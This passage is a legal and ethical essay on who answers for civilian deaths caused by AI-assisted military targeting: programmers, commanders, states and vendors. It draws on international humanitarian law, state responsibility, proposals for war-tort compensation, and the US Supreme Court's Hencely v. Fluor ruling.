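A developer shouldn't be able to use this defence too easily. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an AI agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and that users can't always foresee them. But negligence doesn't normally require anyone to foresee the exact event. The launcher tool's developers could foresee that it would wrongly mark some lorry, even if they couldn't know which one, because even a low error rate means several wrong boxes a day.

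### Should programmers answer for the strike?

Seixas Nunes thinks lawyers too often look for scapegoats when an autonomous weapon goes wrong. Some blame the commander for everything, including software faults the commander couldn't have known about. Others blame the machine, which amounts to blaming nobody. Both groups overlook the programmers and designers, who may know the dangers better than anyone.

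He argues that when a commander asks programmers to prepare a weapon for a particular mission, they help to plan the attack and so owe the constant care that Article 57 requires. Some of their decisions replace the commander's, which can make them commanders in fact. He argues that they should be liable for a war crime if they foresee a substantial risk that using the weapon will violate the law of war, accept that risk, and the violation then occurs. The legal term for this state of mind is dolus eventualis, which is close to recklessness. He expressly rejects liability for negligence.

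In the farm track case, his proposal would cover a programmer who knew that the tool confused lorries with launchers in snow and still loaded it onto an attack drone for a winter mission. It wouldn't cover one who never thought about snow. The moral case is strong because the first programmer accepted the deaths of strangers, much as a reckless commander does.

The legal case is weaker. Seixas Nunes relies partly on an early ruling in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, which read the Rome Statute as allowing dolus eventualis. Judges at the court later rejected that reading, in another case in 2009 and in Lubanga's trial judgment in 2012. Seixas Nunes also accepts that the principle of legality, which forbids punishing people for what wasn't a crime when they did it, may be an obstacle. Describing programmers as commanders is also a stretch, because Article 28 concerns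 control over forces, and a programmer at a company usually doesn't control any soldiers.

The proposal also faces a practical difficulty, because every honest developer of the launcher tool foresees that it will draw some wrong boxes. If foreseeing an error and carrying on made someone a war criminal, only developers who avoided measuring their error rates would be safe. Liability under the proposal therefore depends on whether there was a "substantial risk" and on what the programmer told others. A developer who reports a 3% error rate in snow and recommends against using the tool there leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it, whereas hiding the figure in effect makes that decision for the commander.

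*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame through AI systems, draws a similar line. It assigns primary fault to the user if they overrode sound safeguards, and to the developer if the safeguards were brittle and known to fail in predictable conditions. For the launcher tool, this would mean comparing what the developers knew at delivery with what the army changed afterwards.

Inexperience can also shift fault. Eritrean aircraft struck civilians in 1998, during the war with Ethiopia. The claims commission that examined the attack noted that the pilots and the people who programmed their computers were "utterly inexperienced", and thought two aircraft might have carried the same wrong target data. Inexperience may partly excuse a pilot, but it is much less of an excuse for whoever sent the pilot on the mission, and it can make an experienced vendor's silence worse.

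### Bad, mad and cooked

When a complex automated system fails, the people who designed it may be hard to find, while the operator's name is in the log. The nearest human can then absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

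*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from a tank reading that was misleading. Managers had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Similarly, when Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, news reports focused on the pilots' confusion after ice had blocked the speed sensors. Airbus already knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but had not yet replaced them on that plane.

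The operator doesn't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians couldn't have known about the fault and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. This is an argument for not publicly blaming a strike on operator "error" in the first days after it. Elish is writing about how the public assigns blame, not who is legally liable, though public opinion can influence official inquiries.

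Devitt applies the idea to soldiers. Militaries often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", whom war has left unable to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent people whom an institution puts in situations where they can hardly act well. On this account, people deserve moral blame only if they understand the situation, are able to do the right thing and are free to choose it. Misinformed operators and misled commanders are therefore excused, unless they kept themselves from getting better information.

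Institutions can also call a harm accidental when they could have prevented it. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes three kinds of civilian deaths: genuine accidents, deaths that result from an organisation's own rules, training and procedures, and deaths that commanders foresee and accept as militarily necessary. Ten mistaken strikes under the same ten-second rule are more likely to be the second kind than ten separate accidents.

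This approach risks excusing everybody, because most people in a long chain have incomplete information and each can blame someone else. One test case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had cut the number of people in its test cars from two to one, and its engineers had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The driver was looking at a phone. Devitt thinks it egregious that the driver alone took the legal blame, given decades of evidence that people's attention wanders when they monitor a reliable machine.

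That criticism of Uber is convincing, but it doesn't clear the driver. People can leave their phones alone even though they can't watch an empty road perfectly for hours. Uber can deserve more blame without the driver deserving any less, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them. An operator who was watching football deserves blame for missing the logs, but one who had only ten seconds and a blurred picture doesn't.

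### What a careful person can prove

Due diligence means making the inquiries, taking the precautions and keeping the records that people reasonably expect of someone in a given role. One way it reduces the risk of negligence is by preventing harm. For example, a commander might ask how a tool performs in snow, learn that it made two errors in 60 trials, and use it only in dry country, so that no lorry driver is killed because of an error in snow.

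Records can also prove what someone knew and did. If the harm happens anyway, the commander can produce the question, the answer and the restriction, all dated before the strike. An investigator can also use them to show that the fault lay elsewhere, for instance with a tester who changed the numbers. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan wants legal, technical and operational officials to sign every review, and logs that link each stage of a system's life to identifiable people. The Cove suggests that an operator read out the recommendation, its score, the model's identifier and any warning about its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud before authorising a strike.

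One objection is that all this could protect careless people. A commander can acknowledge four items without thinking about any of them, and a vendor's lawyers can produce a thick file on a tool that nobody has tried in snow. Worse, careful people may look guiltier on paper. An officer who writes "two errors in snow, proceeding because of the threat to the town" has created evidence that they knew the risk, while one who ticks "AI output verified" has not. If investigators punish the first officer and accept the second one's form, people will stop writing down the risks they notice.

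Investigators can avoid this by treating the failure to ask as a fault in itself. The phrase "should have known" in Article 28 and the duty to resolve doubts under Article 57 both support this approach. Investigators also need to judge whether a record reflects a real inquiry, which means that someone asked about the specific tool and operation, asked a person who might know the answer, and asked early enough to change the decision. "Has anyone run this version in snow?" is a better question than "Have all relevant risks been considered?" because it could get an unwelcome answer, whereas people will say yes to the general question.

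Records often show when a commander signed forms without checking anything. If a commander signed 40 verification forms between 17:40 and 18:00, each took an average of 30 seconds. If all 40 have the same wording, so that even the form for a moving vehicle describes a "fixed structure", nobody read them. A few messages in which the commander asks a tester how the system performs in snow, doesn't understand the answer and asks again are better evidence of care than all 40 forms.

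## When do states and companies answer for a lack of care?

A commander's messages may prove that the commander was careful, but that doesn't help the family of the timber lorry's driver. Often no single person has done anything bad enough to punish. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees that anyone will be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. The state that fired and the company that built the system may still owe something to the people harmed.

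### A state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

Under international law, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. No individual has to be guilty, and Boutin explains in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that there is normally no need to prove that an official intended harm. The state must then stop the wrongful conduct, repair the harm and, where appropriate, guarantee that it won't happen again.

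Attribution connects what people did to the state they work for. Whatever soldiers do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, and some scholars think this rule is enough for AI too. Boutin thinks attribution is harder with AI, because the rules are based on a human having acted or failed to act. If an operator has no real influence over what a machine does, it is doubtful that the operator's conduct caused the breach.

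Boutin looks for the person whose conduct explains what the system did. An operator who can see the vehicle directly, and uses the launcher tool only as an aid, is making the state's decision. When an air-defence battery fires in automatic mode, the important decision belongs to the people who switched that mode on and set its limits. When the launcher tool's operator has twenty seconds per box, the important decision could belong to the operator or to the officers who adopted the tool, depending on how much control the operator really had. A future AI might act so independently that no human decision explains its behaviour. Lawyers could then treat the AI itself as an agent of the state, but Boutin is wary of this because it implies that a machine has something like legal personality.

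Boutin concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility for military AI. The dispute about operators probably makes little difference to that conclusion, since somebody always decided to field the system. But the dispute is a good reason for investigators to request the records of that decision as well as the operator's log.

The strike on the school in Minab is simple to attribute, because whichever military or intelligence office made the error, its staff work for the United States. It is harder to establish whether the United States breached an obligation. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and Diego Mauri, in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* called "Killer Pays", concludes that an "honest and reasonable" mistake doesn't breach such rules. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, a Pentagon spokesperson called it an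 "honest mistake", which doesn't address whether the mistake was reasonable. At Minab, evidence that the building was no longer military had been public for about nine years, so even a sincere belief that it was a military target would be hard to defend as reasonable.

Even a strong case needs a court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Victims can't bring claims there themselves, and Mauri adds that state immunity generally keeps them from suing a foreign state in their own country's courts over its military operations.

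### Breaches before anyone fires

A state can also breach its obligations while developing or buying a system. Boutin argues for "compliance-by-design", meaning a state must build its legal obligations into the design, training and testing of military AI. If tests show that a system can't comply, the state must stop the project or redesign it so that people make the decisions the system can't.

A state that buys a system has to look for the same problems by asking the vendor for information and testing the product. Boutin writes that "wilful blindness is not an excuse", so a minister who tells officials not to ask about snow is not protected by not knowing the answer.

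Boutin holds that a state can be responsible at this stage even if nobody has suffered harm. Coco and Dias (2024), however, argue in *'Handle with Care'* that a state breaches the general duty to ensure respect for the law of war only when a violation happens. The two positions are compatible if the duties are separate. A state that skips a required Article 36 review has broken that rule by the time it adopts the weapon, but it has failed to prevent an unlawful strike only once one occurs.

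States can share responsibility for what others do with their help. Suppose a state sends lists of possible launchers to an allied army, expecting the army to check them, but the army fires at every entry. If the state keeps sending lists after repeated mistakes have made it obvious that the army isn't checking them, it may be responsible for its own part. The Arms Trade Treaty also forbids its parties to authorise arms exports they know would be used for war crimes. Boutin thinks the treaty arguably covers AI used in weapons.

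A government must take reasonable steps to stop companies within its jurisdiction from violating human rights, even though it isn't automatically responsible for their conduct. This may mean passing new regulations. When a vendor is multinational, each government may be tempted to leave this to another. Boutin accepts that coordination would help, but doesn't think the company's size or spread excuses a government from acting.

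### What due diligence requires of a state

Coco and Dias describe due diligence as a standard for judging conduct under a "patchwork" of different rules. One of these rules is that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. It comes from a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946, and the court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

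"Knowingly" includes what a state should have known. Coco and Dias argue that, because AI's failures in situations outside its training are well documented, a state may be treated as knowing that such uses could cause harm. Another rule requires states to prevent significant harm across their borders, and a risk of such harm is enough to trigger it. If a state tests an armed robot near a border, for example, it can't wait for the robot to cross before taking precautions. The duty to ensure respect for the law of war also applies in peacetime, and depends on whether a violation was objectively foreseeable.

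Coco and Dias go further on human rights, saying that AI's well-known unpredictability already puts states on notice. That is a good reason to require testing, but it can't by itself prove that a state should have foreseen a particular strike, or due diligence would make states liable for every accident. Crootof (2016) similarly argues in *War Torts* that if general unpredictability counted as a warning, commanders would always be on notice that their human soldiers might commit crimes. A test result showing two errors in 60 trials in snow is a much more specific warning, and a state that has it should do much more.

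What a state must do also depends on its capacity. A country with two AI engineers can't repeat all of a vendor's tests, but it could hire an outside laboratory, ask an ally for its test results, or avoid using the launcher tool in snow. A state that can afford an attack drone but can't afford to test it can choose not to use it. Coco and Dias say that every state must acquire at least the basic institutions it needs to meet its duties, so poverty is only a partial excuse.

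These duties apply to states that develop, buy, sell or use AI. Stronger precautions are appropriate when the possible harm is greater. Coco and Dias suggest assessments throughout a system's life, independent reviewers, and automatic deactivation after a set time or when a safety feature degrades.

### Should a state pay when it did nothing wrong?

Suppose a state does all this and still kills the driver whose tarpaulin looked like a launcher's. The strike was lawful, nobody was careless, and the family has no right to compensation. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, calls this an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict, and proposes an international system of "war torts", civil wrongs for which victims could claim compensation. States would pay for harm to civilians whether or not the attack was lawful.

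*Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares a standing system with the claims commissions that states set up after particular crises, such as the one proposed for Ukraine. Such commissions can help mainly "specific and politically popular populations", while a standing system could also help people whose war gets little attention.

Mauri proposes a narrower scheme for autonomous weapons, modelled on a 1972 convention about damage from spacecraft. Under that convention, a launching state must pay if its satellite falls on a house, even if the state was careful, but if the satellite hits another satellite, the state pays only if it was at fault, because both owners chose to take part in a dangerous activity. Under Mauri's "killer pays" treaty, a state would be liable for malfunctions it should have foreseen and prevented, and would also have to compensate victims of errors it couldn't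 reasonably have prevented. The treaty would set strict testing requirements, and victims might apply directly to a claims commission.

Mauri also considers whether judges could fill the gap without a treaty. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Finland because the authorities should have confiscated a gunman's weapon before a school shooting, even though they had known of no real and immediate risk to the victims. A court could stretch the duty of care in the same way for an autonomous weapon. Mauri finds this unsatisfactory because it strains the existing law and wouldn't apply to states outside such courts' jurisdiction.

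The most practical objection is that states won't agree to pay. Mauri admits that the first states to field autonomous weapons may refuse to sign. The space convention isn't very encouraging either. After a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed and never expressly accepted liability. But the United States already makes voluntary payments to some victims without admitting fault. A no-fault scheme wouldn't require an admission, which might make it easier to accept, but governments could no longer choose whom they pay and how much.

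Abraham argues in *Frameworks for Accountability* that states should owe compensation only for breaking the law of war, and that war torts blur the difference between wrongs and harms that the law permits. This is a reason to keep payments for wrongs separate from payments for permitted harms, with different names and findings. It is a weaker reason to pay the family nothing, since someone can owe compensation for a dangerous activity without having done wrong. Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate* that liability without fault would probably disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. For instance, an army might hide launchers among houses partly to increase the compensation its enemy owes.

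Armies could also treat payment as a licence to harm civilians. Suppose an army could prevent 20 civilian deaths a year by spending $2 million on more analysts. If it owed $50,000 for each death, hiring them would save only $1 million in payments, less than they cost. At $500,000 per death, it would save $10 million. Armies currently owe nothing for deaths in lawful attacks, so they have even less financial reason to hire the analysts. Payment is dangerous if it is set too low or replaces the duty to take precautions. It should still be illegal for an army to pay for deaths instead of taking feasible steps to prevent them.

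### Who can sue in an American court?

Companies can face ordinary lawsuits, but soldiers and foreign victims who sue in the United States meet several obstacles. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026) removed a large one. That obstacle is easier to understand after looking at the government's own protection.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. Its exceptions include claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. Both would apply to a family in Minab. Under the Feres doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in 1950, American service members can't sue the government under the act for injuries connected with their service. They may receive military or veterans' benefits, but those don't require anyone to establish who was careless.

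A victim might therefore sue the company instead. The main defence for companies that supply equipment comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and the pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract had required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that a supplier can escape liability for such a design if it meets three conditions:

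- the government approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The court added the third condition because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet. They might lose the contract if they gave a warning, and they would face no liability for staying silent.

Some lower courts gave companies much broader protection in war. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit that families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. Other courts later developed "battlefield preemption", which blocked state-law negligence claims against contractors who were part of combat operations under military command. The Fourth Circuit's version applied even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

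### What *Hencely v. Fluor* changed

In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the company Fluor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five other people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, had confronted Nayeb before Nayeb could reach a larger crowd, and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors had let Nayeb take tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. He also went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack, although base rules required Fluor to escort him.

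Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case, but on 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Hencely by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law doesn't block such a claim if the government neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. The military had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but it hadn't told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the justices sent the case back to the lower courts, so their ruling didn't decide whether Fluor must pay.

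Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that a trial would draw a jury into judging military decisions. Fluor planned to blame the Army, which had known about Nayeb's past links to the Taliban and approved him anyway. Fluor's lawyers might demand secret documents and question commanders. This is a real problem, and AI cases would raise it too, since a vendor will nearly always say that the military used its product badly. But blocking every claim would also protect a contractor that ignored the military's instructions, which would not help preserve military authority.

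The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the change as a shift from a categorical rule to an inquiry into specific conduct. A company can no longer end a case just by showing that the harm happened in a war. The court has to ask whose decision the victim is challenging.

### A vendor that hid a known defect

Suppose a vendor knows that its tool for detecting launchers mistakes lorries for launchers in snow, and deletes the results that show this before selling the tool to the US Army. An American drone using the tool then attacks an American supply lorry and injures the soldier driving it. The Feres doctrine bars the soldier from suing the government, so the soldier sues the vendor.

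| What happened before the sale | The vendor's defence |
|---|---|
| The Army specified accuracy but left the design to the vendor | Probably fails, because the Army didn't choose the defect |
| The vendor sold the Army its standard commercial model | Generally fails |
| The Army approved a detailed design, and the vendor hid the defect | Fails, because the vendor gave no warning |
| The Army approved the same design after a clear warning about snow | Probably succeeds |

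The first row follows an example in *Boyle* that Thomas quotes. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. AI will often be closer to the air conditioner than to the helicopter hatch, because an army can specify an error rate but can't write precise specifications for everything a model learns in training. Even if the vendor loses the defence, the driver would still have to prove negligence to hold it liable, including that an honest warning would have prevented the attack.

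Hencely's case was about supervising a worker, so courts still have to work out how the ruling applies to software that helps choose targets. If the victim is a foreign civilian, the vendor will argue that a commander decided to fire and that the claim challenges a military decision. The best reply for the victim's family is that the military can't have decided to accept a danger the vendor hid from it. That argument seems right, but a court might disagree, or the government might withhold the evidence as a state secret.

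In the last row of the table, the vendor warned the Army and so keeps its defence, the Army ignored the warning, and the soldier can't sue the Army. The rules reward vendors for disclosing problems to the Army but give the Army little financial reason to act on what it learns.

### How liability affects testing, disclosure and records

Suppose a snow test costs a vendor $2 million, there is a 30% chance that the tool has a dangerous defect, and the defect would cause $20 million of harm. If victims have only a 5% chance of winning compensation, the vendor's expected liability from not testing is

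0.3 × 0.05 × $20 million = $0.3 million,

so skipping the test is cheaper. If the chance of winning is 50%, the figure is $3 million and the test pays for itself. *Hencely* should raise that chance from close to zero for some claims, but secrecy and the difficulty of proving causation may keep it well below 50%.

States face a weaker version of the same pressure. Abraham explains that the ICJ can order compensation for harm but not punitive damages. If only one mistaken strike in five leads to a payment, a state pays for only a fifth of the harm it causes, even when each payment covers the full harm from that strike.

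The duty to warn in *Boyle* has a weakness too. It covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a vendor that never tests in snow has nothing to disclose about snow. A vendor that should have known of a danger can be liable for ordinary negligence, but only if the *Boyle* defence doesn't block the claim. The buyer can fix this by making a snow test a condition of the contract. Courts should also give little credit to a warning that the tool "may perform unpredictably in some conditions", because a vendor could attach that to every product and it wouldn't help a commander decide anything.

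Contractors were preparing to reconsider risk and pricing after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). The Army may therefore pay for some of this liability through higher prices. That is acceptable if careful vendors can charge less than careless ones. The liability could also drive out small companies that can't afford insurance. The government could agree to cover their losses, but the agreement should exclude defects that a vendor knew about and hid. Otherwise, vendors would have much less reason to disclose defects.

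Liability can discourage people from keeping records, since a victim's lawyer may later use them. Courts can reverse this incentive by counting missing records against whoever should have kept them. Abraham describes a 2022 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in which the ICJ placed most of the burden of proof for harm in occupied territory on the occupying state. Under a similar rule for military AI, a court would assume that a missing log supported the victim's account unless the ministry or vendor could show otherwise. No-fault compensation would also give the ministry less to gain by hiding the log, because it would owe the lorry driver's family the same sum whatever the log showed about who was careless.
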